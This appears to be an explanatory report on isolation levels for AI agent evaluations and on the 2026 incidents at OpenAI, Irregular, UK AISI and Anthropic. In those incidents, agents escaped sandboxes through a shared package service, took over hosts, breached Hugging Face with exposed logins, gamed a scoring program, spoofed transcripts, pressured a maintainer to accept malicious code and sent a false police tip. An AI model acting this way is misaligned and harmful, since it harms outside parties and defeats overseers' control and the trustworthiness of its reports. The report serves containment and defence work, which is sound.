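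If the harness stops a run by no longer passing messages to the model, the agent can't make new decisions, but a program it started earlier may keep running in the sandbox. Shutting down the sandbox ends that program too, but not any copy on another computer.

The stopping mechanism must also be somewhere the agent can't change it. Auto mode's default rules block Claude from disabling logs or editing its own permission settings, but the monitor enforcing those rules sometimes misses violations. A control outside the sandbox is safer, provided the agent has no credentials for it. For example, an agent that controls only a virtual machine's guest kernel can't prevent the host from switching the machine off.

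## How are isolation levels graded, and what does each cost?

Setting up a test means choosing the boundary, network rules, credentials, records and stops together. Organisations that run many tests avoid repeating this work by defining a few isolation levels in advance and assigning each test to one. Published schemes differ in what they measure and how many levels they have, so "high isolation" means little unless the scheme is named.

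### UK AISI's three axes

The sandboxing protocol that UK AISI released with its toolkit in August 2025 grades isolation on three separate axes:

- The tooling axis covers which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code at all.
- The host axis covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to, or damaging, the machine underneath.
- The network axis covers what the model can reach over a network, including the internet.

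The toolkit was built partly because existing sandboxes offered fixed combinations of restrictions. Some, for example, ran Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to files. Different tests need different permissions. A test of chemistry knowledge may need no tools, and a model that can only write text has little use for an open network. A programming test has to let the model run code, so the evaluator gives up most of the protection on the tooling axis and relies on the other two. A test of whether an agent can break out of a container needs a stronger boundary around that container.

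The toolkit offers three set-ups, each as a plugin for Inspect. Docker Compose runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages containers across a cluster of machines, starting or stopping them as demand changes, and suits more complex environments. Proxmox manages virtual machines and is for high-risk evaluations. The three differ mainly on the host axis, so choosing Proxmox does not determine what the agent can do over the network.

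UK AISI's own tests in July 2026 are the clearest example of why this matters. The agents ran in virtual machines with open internet access, so the set-up was strict on the host axis and about as lax as possible on the network axis. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but some acted against real people over the internet connection they had been given. A scale based only on host isolation would have ranked this test near the top, and a reviewer who saw only that rank would have had no reason to worry.

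Another limitation of the three axes is that they describe what an agent can reach but not how soon anyone would notice that it had reached too far. Two tests with identical grades on all three could therefore carry quite different risks. In July, UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch that evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring detected the activity only after the fact.

### METR's two levels

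METR uses a ladder with only two steps, "standard" and "strict", in its testing system, Hawk. At either level a sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other evaluations or the cluster's own controls. A standard sandbox is usually an ordinary container in which the agent may be an administrator, and the author of the task decides what it can reach. A strict sandbox differs in three ways:

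- Programs inside it cannot gain privileges they did not start with.
- The person launching the evaluation decides what it can reach, and the task's author cannot add to that.
- A hardened boundary, either gVisor or a microVM, keeps its programs away from the machine's own kernel.

METR recommends strict for every evaluation that can run that way, and reports that most tasks need no changes.

Hawk's two isolation levels, standard and strict, are easy to use, but exceptions let researchers change some controls separately, much as if each were graded on its own axis. One setting gives a strict sandbox access to the entire internet. Another lets it use a GPU, the type of processor that machine-learning work needs. None of Hawk's hardened boundaries can pass a GPU through, so the part of the sandbox that uses one runs as an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel, though it keeps the other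 strict controls. A researcher can also run a standard test in a microVM without changing its privileges or network. A reviewer therefore has to read the settings as well as the level, because one test marked "strict" may have no network at all, another may have the whole internet, and a third may run partly without a kernel boundary.

METR's more useful idea may be how Hawk behaves when it cannot provide the requested isolation level. If a task requests internet access and the person launching it has allowed none, or if the cluster has no hardened boundary installed, Hawk does not start the run, rather than silently continuing with a weaker sandbox. Within a batch of tests, a setting on one test can raise the level but never lower it. Hawk is less strict about allowlists. If the launcher's list omits a site that the task's list includes, Hawk drops the site without an error, and the researcher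 finds out from failed connections during the test. That mistake wastes a run but doesn't endanger anyone.

Default settings can matter as much as isolation levels. Inspect's automatically generated container has no network access, but UK AISI warns that a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that blocks the network. Docker's default then allows outbound internet access. A configuration file that doesn't mention networking would leave an agent offline in Hawk but online in plain Inspect, so someone who copied a task from Hawk to plain Inspect could drop several grades on the network axis without editing the file.

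Hawk also shows why tooling needs its own axis. Some model providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers. Requests for these tools go straight from the provider to the internet, so the sandbox's network rules don't affect them. METR tells researchers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and the operator of a Hawk installation can set it to reject these requests for strict evaluations. The error message names the rejected tool but not the setting that would permit it, because the model under evaluation might read the message.

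### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic thinks of risk as the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance of failure, but the possible damage grows as models become more capable and people give them more access. Containment limits that damage. Sometimes no limit seems low enough, and in April 2026 Anthropic judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for a release.

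The company chose a different isolation design for each of its three products and compared the designs' overhead and what they leave exposed. The chat service only has to start a gVisor container, which should contain any damage. Claude Code's process sandbox adds very little delay, but it relies on the user's judgement and exposes the project folder. Cowork doesn't rely on the user's judgement, but it has to start a full virtual machine and exposes the shared folder.

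These designs can't be ranked on a single scale either. Cowork puts more of the user's property at risk than the chat service does, even though Anthropic isolates it with a virtual machine, which normally separates an agent from the host more firmly than the chat service's gVisor does. A label such as "virtual machine" therefore indicates how strong the boundary is, but not how dangerous the deployment is.

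### Scales for thieves and for outside evaluators

A scale can also grade protection against people. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, sets out the best-known example, which has five security levels for model weights, each corresponding to a more capable attacker. In order, the attackers are amateurs, professional hackers looking for easy targets, criminal syndicates and insiders, the most capable states in their routine operations, and those same states in their highest-priority operations. Anthropic's programme for protecting weights sits somewhere around the middle of this scale. The levels measure protection against theft, so a high level is very weak evidence that a developer contains its agents well.

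A developer that lets an outside organisation test an unreleased model also risks misuse of that access by the organisation or by someone who hacks it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the usual grades of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development records.

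Hurel and colleagues consider these terms too loose for deciding on security measures. They distinguish six types of access, ranging from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and set them against seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from its outputs
- manipulation of the model
- evasion of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
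- access that continues after it should have ended

Each combination gets a severity rating, which helps determine which technical, procedural or contractual protections to use and whether the developer or the evaluator must provide them. The report calls on the field to agree on common language and shared access tiers. It argues that developers now hold back access over security concerns, and that evaluators lack the information they need to do good work.

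The ratings are judgements drawn from consultations and three online workshops in late 2025, which together involved 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The proposal covers closed models and private or independent evaluators, so it does not apply to government bodies such as UK AISI.

Shared access tiers would probably speed up negotiations, but they cannot serve as isolation levels, and a more restrictive access tier can even mean weaker isolation. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can test the model behind an air gap, but that creates another copy that could be stolen. Black-box access avoids the extra copy but rules out the air gap.

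### Who assigns the level

Under UK AISI's protocol, an evaluation's senior responsible owner, who is accountable for it, and the technical leads choose its isolation grade together, case by case, without a formula. UK AISI intends the protocol to give them a shared vocabulary for an evaluation's risks and the protections that fit them. In general, a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation needs a more secure sandbox. An evaluation that tests whether agents can escape would therefore get a stronger host boundary than a routine coding test, even if both used the same model.

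Decisions of this kind go out of date. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and by its own account did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, but its hacking tests kept open access after the reason for allowing it no longer held. Someone now has to argue for internet access each time. This seems better, mainly because forgetting to review a decision no longer leaves the connection open.

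In Hawk, the operator of the installation sets the default isolation level, and the researcher who launches an evaluation can choose another. The task's author controls the network at the standard level, but the researcher controls it at the strict level. This is sensible, because the author may have written the task long ago for a much weaker model, while the researcher knows which model will run it.

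The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, wrote its guidance of 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, primarily for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, who authorise tests of models' cyber capabilities. The guidance covers measuring those capabilities and preparing models for use in cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which someone has reduced the model's safeguards.

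Under the guidance, organisations should start with threat modelling, or working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. Besides following the advice on credentials and shutdown drills, they should fix the weaknesses they find and use lessons from incidents and earlier evaluations to improve later tests. Using those lessons would help with the problem UK AISI had, if someone checks whether old decisions still make sense for new models.

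The directorate excludes agents in production, meaning those in regular use by an organisation, and covers them in a companion guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the companion to 1 May 2026 and lists security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as its publishers. The companion guide therefore applies once an agent has passed its tests and starts work on a live network, even though the agent's abilities have not changed.

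### What each set-up requires

How much work it takes to set up a sandbox depends on what an organisation already has. Inspect includes Docker support. The Kubernetes plugin needs a cluster, and UK AISI's *inspect-k8s-sandbox 0.4.0* (2026) cautions that the plugin was developed around the institute's own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to modify it or adopt some of the same conventions. gVisor can be simple to add. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* describes one type of managed cluster that enables it automatically and another in which the user must first create a suitable group of machines.

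Moving from containers to full virtual machines takes more effort. Inspect's Kubernetes plugin accepts the same configuration files as Docker, but according to UK AISI the Proxmox plugin does not. An evaluator who decides halfway through a project that a test is riskier than it looked would have to rewrite the environment's configuration in a different format, which makes it tempting to leave the test where it is. Hawk reduces this temptation because changing one setting is usually enough to move the same task into a microVM.

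The table compares common set-ups. Kata is open-source software that runs containers inside microVMs.

| Set-up | Set-up work | Isolation | Audit | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Claude Code) | Very little, but users must understand the commands they approve | Host's kernel; writes only in the project folder; no network by default | | The user can interrupt the agent |
| Docker container (Inspect) | Built in; the evaluator must install security updates | Host's kernel; no network in the default configuration | Inspect logs commands from outside the container | Inspect removes the container when the task ends |
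| Kubernetes container (Hawk, standard) | Needs a cluster | Usually the machine's kernel; no internet unless the task requests it | Inspect logs commands from outside the container | Separate commands for a graceful stop and immediate deletion |
| gVisor (Hawk, strict) | Automatic on some managed clusters, manual on others; no GPU | gVisor's own kernel; no internet unless the researcher allows it | Inspect logs commands from outside the sandbox | Separate commands for a graceful stop and immediate deletion |
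| MicroVM (Hawk with Kata) | The operator must install it; no GPU | Its own kernel; by default, a proxy outside the machine filters traffic | Records of program starts and of all data that crosses the boundary | Separate stop and deletion commands; designed to halt if it loses certain records |
| Full virtual machine (Inspect with Proxmox) | Needs a different configuration from containers | Its own kernel; intended for high-risk evaluations | Inspect logs commands from outside the machine | |
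| Full virtual machine (Cowork) | None for the user beyond choosing a folder | Its own kernel; only the shared folder is visible | Administrators can export event logs afterwards | Session tokens are revocable |
| Air-gapped machine | The evaluator must download tools and images in advance | No network connection | | |

Shutting down a sandbox includes clean-up, which can fail. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for programmers adding new types of sandbox to Inspect, warns that an evaluator who interrupts a test may also interrupt its clean-up. New types therefore need a second clean-up routine that runs at the end of the whole task, plus a command for removing leftovers by hand. Evaluators who turn clean-up off, for instance to study what an agent left behind, must remember to remove the sandbox themselves. To limit delays, Hawk refuses any task whose settings would let a sandbox take more than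 30 seconds to close.

Even at the strict level, METR leaves two protections off by default because most tasks were not built for them: running the agent without administrator rights and making the main file system read-only. If a researcher turns off administrator rights, a task whose software expects to start as an administrator fails on every test item. A read-only file system needs extra storage that Hawk does not install. Researchers sometimes have people take a test to compare them with a model, but this isn't possible under strict isolation because people have no way to log in.

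A sandbox also needs upkeep. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where the team hardened the agents' virtual machines in three rounds between early February and early March 2026. By then the machines were running different software versions, and some lacked security controls that others had. One agent's settings file held 12 keys to outside services. Maiti's design gives each kind of agent its own allowlist, so research agents can reach a code-hosting site and operations agents can reach a messaging service. The network addresses behind such services change, so someone, or some extra software, has to keep the lists current. Developers also ask for temporary exceptions. This maintenance work grows with the number of agents, and without it a strict isolation level gradually becomes looser.

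### What isolation costs in speed

gVisor barely slows an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. Maiti reports that it added about 2 to 5 milliseconds whenever an agent opened a network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Even if every request needed a new connection, the delay would add at most 1% to the wait (5 ÷ 500), and less than 0.1% in the best case. Reading files in sequence was about 20–40% slower, but this hardly affected response times because little of the agents' work depended on it.

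These are approximate figures from one company. An agent that searches large archives or compiles big programs does far more work on its own machine, so slower file access would noticeably delay it. In the Airlock trial, local work also slowed markedly, but this added little to the total time because the agent spent most of it waiting for the model.

Start-up times vary more, partly because people measure different things. Firecracker can start a microVM in an eighth of a second, but METR warns that the first Kata sandbox on a new machine can take a few minutes if its image (the package of files from which a sandbox starts) is large. The delay comes from copying the image onto the virtual machine's own disk, and later sandboxes on that machine start normally. This may be the biggest drawback for someone who wants to run one quick test on a new machine, but a researcher who runs thousands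 of tests on the same machines barely notices it.

METR has also measured the price of keeping a good record. In Hawk's more closely watched Kata sandboxes, no program can start until the system has recorded it. METR ran a loop that started one program after another on half a processor, and compared this with a Kata sandbox in which programs do not wait:

| Loops running at once | Program starts per second, with the wait | Program starts per second, without it |
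|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 35 | about 410 |
| 8 | about 190 | about 360 |
| 64 | no difference | no difference |

Both sandboxes use the same kind of virtual machine, so auditing probably accounts for most of the gap, not the hypervisor. The delay adds up when work happens one step at a time. Building a large piece of software might involve starting 20,000 small programs. At these rates, starting them in sequence would take nine and a half minutes with the wait and about 50 seconds without it. If the build ran many programs in parallel, the difference would shrink or vanish.

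Recording also limits how much data an agent can move. Hawk's Kata set-up records every byte that enters or leaves the virtual machine and shuts the machine down after about 8 gigabytes, counting command output and copied files. An agent that downloads a large dataset could lose its sandbox without having done anything wrong, so METR advises putting such data in the image beforehand. The system also does not start a program if it fails to record it within 10 seconds. Ghosh made a similar choice in Tracekit Box. The drawback is that a fault in the recorder can end a legitimate test.

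Memory and processing power are also less flexible in a microVM. A container can often briefly borrow spare capacity from its machine, but the microVMs that Hawk uses at the strict level on some installations get exactly what the task requested, or by default about 2 gigabytes of memory and half a processor. Some software doesn't run in them at all, including web browsers with their usual built-in sandbox, which needs kernel features that these microVMs lack. METR suggests using gVisor for tasks that need such software, so a test that involves browsing may have to run behind a different boundary from the one its risk would otherwise call for.

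### When a slow sandbox lowers a score

A slow sandbox can affect test results. Many coding tests give a program a time limit and count an overrun as a wrong answer. UK AISI points out that a time-out may mean either that the program ran too long or that the sandbox failed to respond. Inspect now lets each type of sandbox report which of these happened, so that a scoring function can exclude sandbox failures. Where the sandbox doesn't report the cause, older scoring functions count every time-out as a program failure, so a model could score worse on an unreliable cluster than on a reliable one.

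Better error reports solve only part of the problem. Suppose a correct program takes 20 seconds in an ordinary container and 40 seconds behind a slower boundary. If the limit is 30 seconds, the model loses the point behind the slower boundary, even when the timeout is reported accurately. Anyone comparing scores from standard and strict sandboxes has to check that the time limits allowed for the difference in speed. Otherwise, stricter containment could make a model look less capable than it is, just as testing without the internet can.

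### What isolation costs in attention

A less isolated agent needs more supervision, and the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests suggests that people supervise poorly. The process sandbox cut those requests by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 now sees about 16. Both figures come from Anthropic and cover one product, and neither measures accidents. The remaining requests are probably riskier on average, since they concern actions that the sandbox would otherwise block. The figures don't show whether people read those 16 more carefully than they read the original 100.

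Anthropic found that experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They watched for signs that the agent had gone off course instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working, because agents are writing longer and more ambitious commands and people increasingly run several agents at once.

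A tighter boundary can save the user time overall. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action. Setting up the container takes some effort, but the user no longer has to spend time clicking "approve".

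## What failed in the incidents of 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, the testing company Irregular, UK AISI and Anthropic each reported that agents had acted on computers or people outside their assigned work. Some agents were in sandboxes that should have had no internet connection, while others had open internet access by design. The safeguards that failed therefore differed between cases, and several had little to do with the sandbox.

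### OpenAI's intended isolation

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's later technical report, each run had its own container, OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, and the packages came through the company's internal package service.

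This service gave the sandboxes an indirect path to the internet and also connected them to one another. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for it, and agents could use that login to store files as well as download packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a data file for a training task stored a note asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found notes like this and started adding their own, turning the service into what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared login permitted everything the agents did to create it.

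### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
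| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and began a full response |

The first three warnings came before the agents entered Hugging Face, so detection was not the main problem. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the service a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found in the server, then restarted the same kind of test.

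The repair lasted less than two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July and blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses around midday. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used it to open a page on the public internet. They later exploited another previously unknown flaw in the product.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The boundary around the containers also failed. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out through the package service instead.

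The agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents combined exposed logins with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also used four accounts on four other services, including one for relaying traffic and one for storing data.

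Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents only on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

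Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into systems inside OpenAI. On 19 July, some of them used a publicly known kernel flaw to take control of the host machine. In a separate run, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left where anyone on the package service could read it. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack, then took over a cluster and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

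The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about three days, but the wider failure lasted almost eight weeks. The agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and OpenAI did not block ExploitGym until 20 July. The agents' access was not continuous during that time, but OpenAI could not reliably control it.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate how the agents had behaved. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report, which names Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days working at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their findings, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

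About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That is nearly 60 messages per agent, and it means about 500 agents used the board without joining the attack.

The investigators' account of the motive differs from OpenAI's first one. In July, OpenAI said the agents had gone to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days on getting the scoring program to accept cheats. According to noze, the motive the investigators reconstructed was to understand that program. If the investigators are right, keeping the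 solutions off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents could already cheat and still wanted to know what the scoring program would accept.

Some agents also tried to tamper with records. Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, but OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if agents falsified the transcripts while the harness kept accurate logs elsewhere. Either way, an investigator with only the transcripts could have been misled about what some agents did.

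### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. Hard tasks tend to require more reasoning, so it is difficult to say how much task difficulty and longer reasoning each contributed. Either way, OpenAI was letting persistent agents reason at length about problems that may have had no legitimate solution.

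Training had made this worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the model probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. Some training tasks had broken tools or missing files, and the model was sometimes rewarded for working around these problems in unintended ways.

OpenAI attributes the July attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. "Rare" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own chronology, which shows that most elements of the attack had appeared before, though not at the same scale. Agents first wrote a file to the package service in April. In May, agents in an unrelated research workload used exposed Hugging Face logins to create files and programs on that company's site.

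### What OpenAI changed

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed the package service from this research environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM, initially with no outbound network access. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had first called this a pre-release model, but later said it was a research prototype never intended for release.

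OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses the indirect route as well as the direct one. High-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two independent sets of network rules, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service the sandboxes can still reach. It is also adding sensors to hosts and building tools that can halt a whole category of evaluations at once.

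OpenAI's monitors now read models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. The change most relevant to the missed warnings is that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff let the run continue even after confirming that agents were misusing the package service. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

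OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had been on the internet for about three days by then. But the June alert also reached people in time and they did not stop the run, so the monitoring will help only if staff follow the new rule.

In another retrospective test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products. This is reassuring for customers but less helpful for capability tests, which run without many of those protections.

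### Irregular's accidental internet connection

Irregular's tests failed in a simpler way. They were hacking exercises that, according to OpenAI, should have been offline, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how this led to attacks on a real site. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that they believed was unused, but it matched a little-known real domain.

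The instructions gave the model the simulated company's name and internal addresses. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, models went to the real domain, mistook it for part of the exercise and gained access to a production database. One model also visited a site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials.

The network mistake and the naming mistake caused the harm together. If the network block had worked, the name would not have mattered, and if no real company had used the name, the models could not have confused one with the target. The models had also been told that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to assume that any site they could reach was simulated.

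Irregular took action after working on the issue with one of its customers. It notified OpenAI on 29 July. It says a customer first disclosed the problem on 30 July, the day Anthropic announced three incidents and traced them to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Irregular also says all the later public disclosures concern the same underlying issue. The three companies' announcements should therefore not be counted as separate containment failures.

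Irregular does not say how long the connection was open, but it explains why its logs did not reveal the problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Hacking tests also produce logs full of attacks, most of which are legitimate. If a monitor raised a false alarm in 1% of runs, reviewers would dismiss about 100 false alarms for every real incident.

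That difficulty applies mainly to monitors that judge commands. If a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to an outside site is a sign that something is wrong, whatever the agent does there. Irregular's explanation is therefore stronger for tests that allowed internet access than for tests that customers expected to be offline.

Irregular disabled the scenario, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties knew. It is expanding manual review and has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree in writing with customers on each test's setup and to recheck fictional names before every run because people constantly register new domains.

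The customers also changed their practices. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them after imposing new requirements on the testers. Anthropic also added its real-time classifier.

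### UK AISI's deliberate internet connection

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It was comparing an established cyber range with a new one and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. The instructions named the simulated networks that agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but they did not explain what agents could and could not do on the internet.

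Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

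The agents did not break out of their virtual machines, but they were still able to cooperate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's model had left in public. These agents used the open internet, while the agents at OpenAI had communicated through a shared internal service. In both cases, using separate sandboxes did not isolate the runs from each other.

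On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises the origin of traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. UK AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days before the alert.

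The task instructions also contained a mistake that, in a number of runs, made the agent believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. UK AISI thinks such tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, much as the unsolved tasks did at OpenAI. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and spent the next two months making changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, it announced that it had met the three commitments it made after the incident. It had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments, and worked on how it makes decisions about risk. UK AISI called this the first phase of continuing work. It could resume most, but not all, of its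 evaluations. In August it had also started auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and it was working out the scope of an independent review with METR.

### Anthropic's incidents on ordinary websites

The actions Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, such as the form submissions Southern reported, involved ordinary websites. According to Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

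The models had live web access, so they had no network boundary to break. The main protections against an unwanted submission were apparently the sites' own restrictions and the models' judgement, and neither was reliable.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Submitting a form doesn't require advanced hacking skills, so limiting strict controls to the most capable models would not have prevented this.

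Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, which removes this risk there. The suspension does not cover Claude's other internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place.

### Which safeguards failed?

The table treats Anthropic's July incidents together with Irregular's because they arose from the same problem.

| Case | Host boundary | Network rule | Credentials | Monitoring | Task design |
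|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May–July | Failed: agents took over a virtual machine and later a host | Failed: the package service provided an indirect route | Failed: many workloads shared a login, and agents used exposed outside logins | Detected problems early, but staff did not stop the run | Many tasks may have been impossible |
| Irregular and Anthropic, disclosed in July | No failure reported | Failed: a mistake left the internet open | Agents obtained credentials on outside sites | Failed: rare incidents went unnoticed among legitimate attacks | A fictional name matched a real domain |
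| UK AISI, 25–28 July | Held | Open by choice | An agent reused a token that another agent had exposed | General monitoring raised the alarm after up to three days | Some instructions implied there was no permitted solution |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | No failure reported | Open by choice | No failure reported | Slow: one action took about two months to come to light | No failure reported |

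Only OpenAI reported a failure of the host boundary, the part of a sandbox on which isolation methods are usually ranked. In every case, agents had a way to reach the internet, and monitoring did not lead anyone to stop them in time.

### Was it all misconfiguration?

Some commentators played the incidents down. The consultancy Public Digital (2026) called what happened at UK AISI "far more mundane" than AI going rogue. Hexnode, a software vendor, described the UK AISI and Irregular incidents as failures of evaluation controls rather than models breaking out. The broadest form of this claim is that every incident was only a misconfiguration, so the remedy is to set up the tests correctly.

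In Irregular's case, someone left a connection open, and the models exploited a poorly secured website. Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into that site. It also thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though perhaps not once models become stronger.

UK AISI's incident doesn't fit well as either a sandbox escape or a misconfiguration. The institute correctly stated that no model had escaped its sandbox, which CyberScoop singled out as a critical difference from the earlier incidents. But the network also worked the way UK AISI had set it up to work, and the institute's error was that it misjudged how models would use it. The instructions did contain mistakes, but these can't explain the runs in which the instructions were adequate.

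Configuration error explains OpenAI's case least well. The shared login and the outdated kernel were ordinary mistakes that careful administrators might have avoided. But the agents also found flaws in the package service that its own developer did not know about, and no one can remove an unknown flaw by correcting a setting. The security experts who spoke to Alspach wanted an air gap instead of better settings because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's network controls. The decision to let the run continue in June was not a configuration error either.

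The claim also doesn't account for differences between models. In UK AISI's tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. All seven models had open internet access. The numbers are small, most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and weaker models may not have got far enough to take such actions. Even so, open internet access alone can't explain the pattern.

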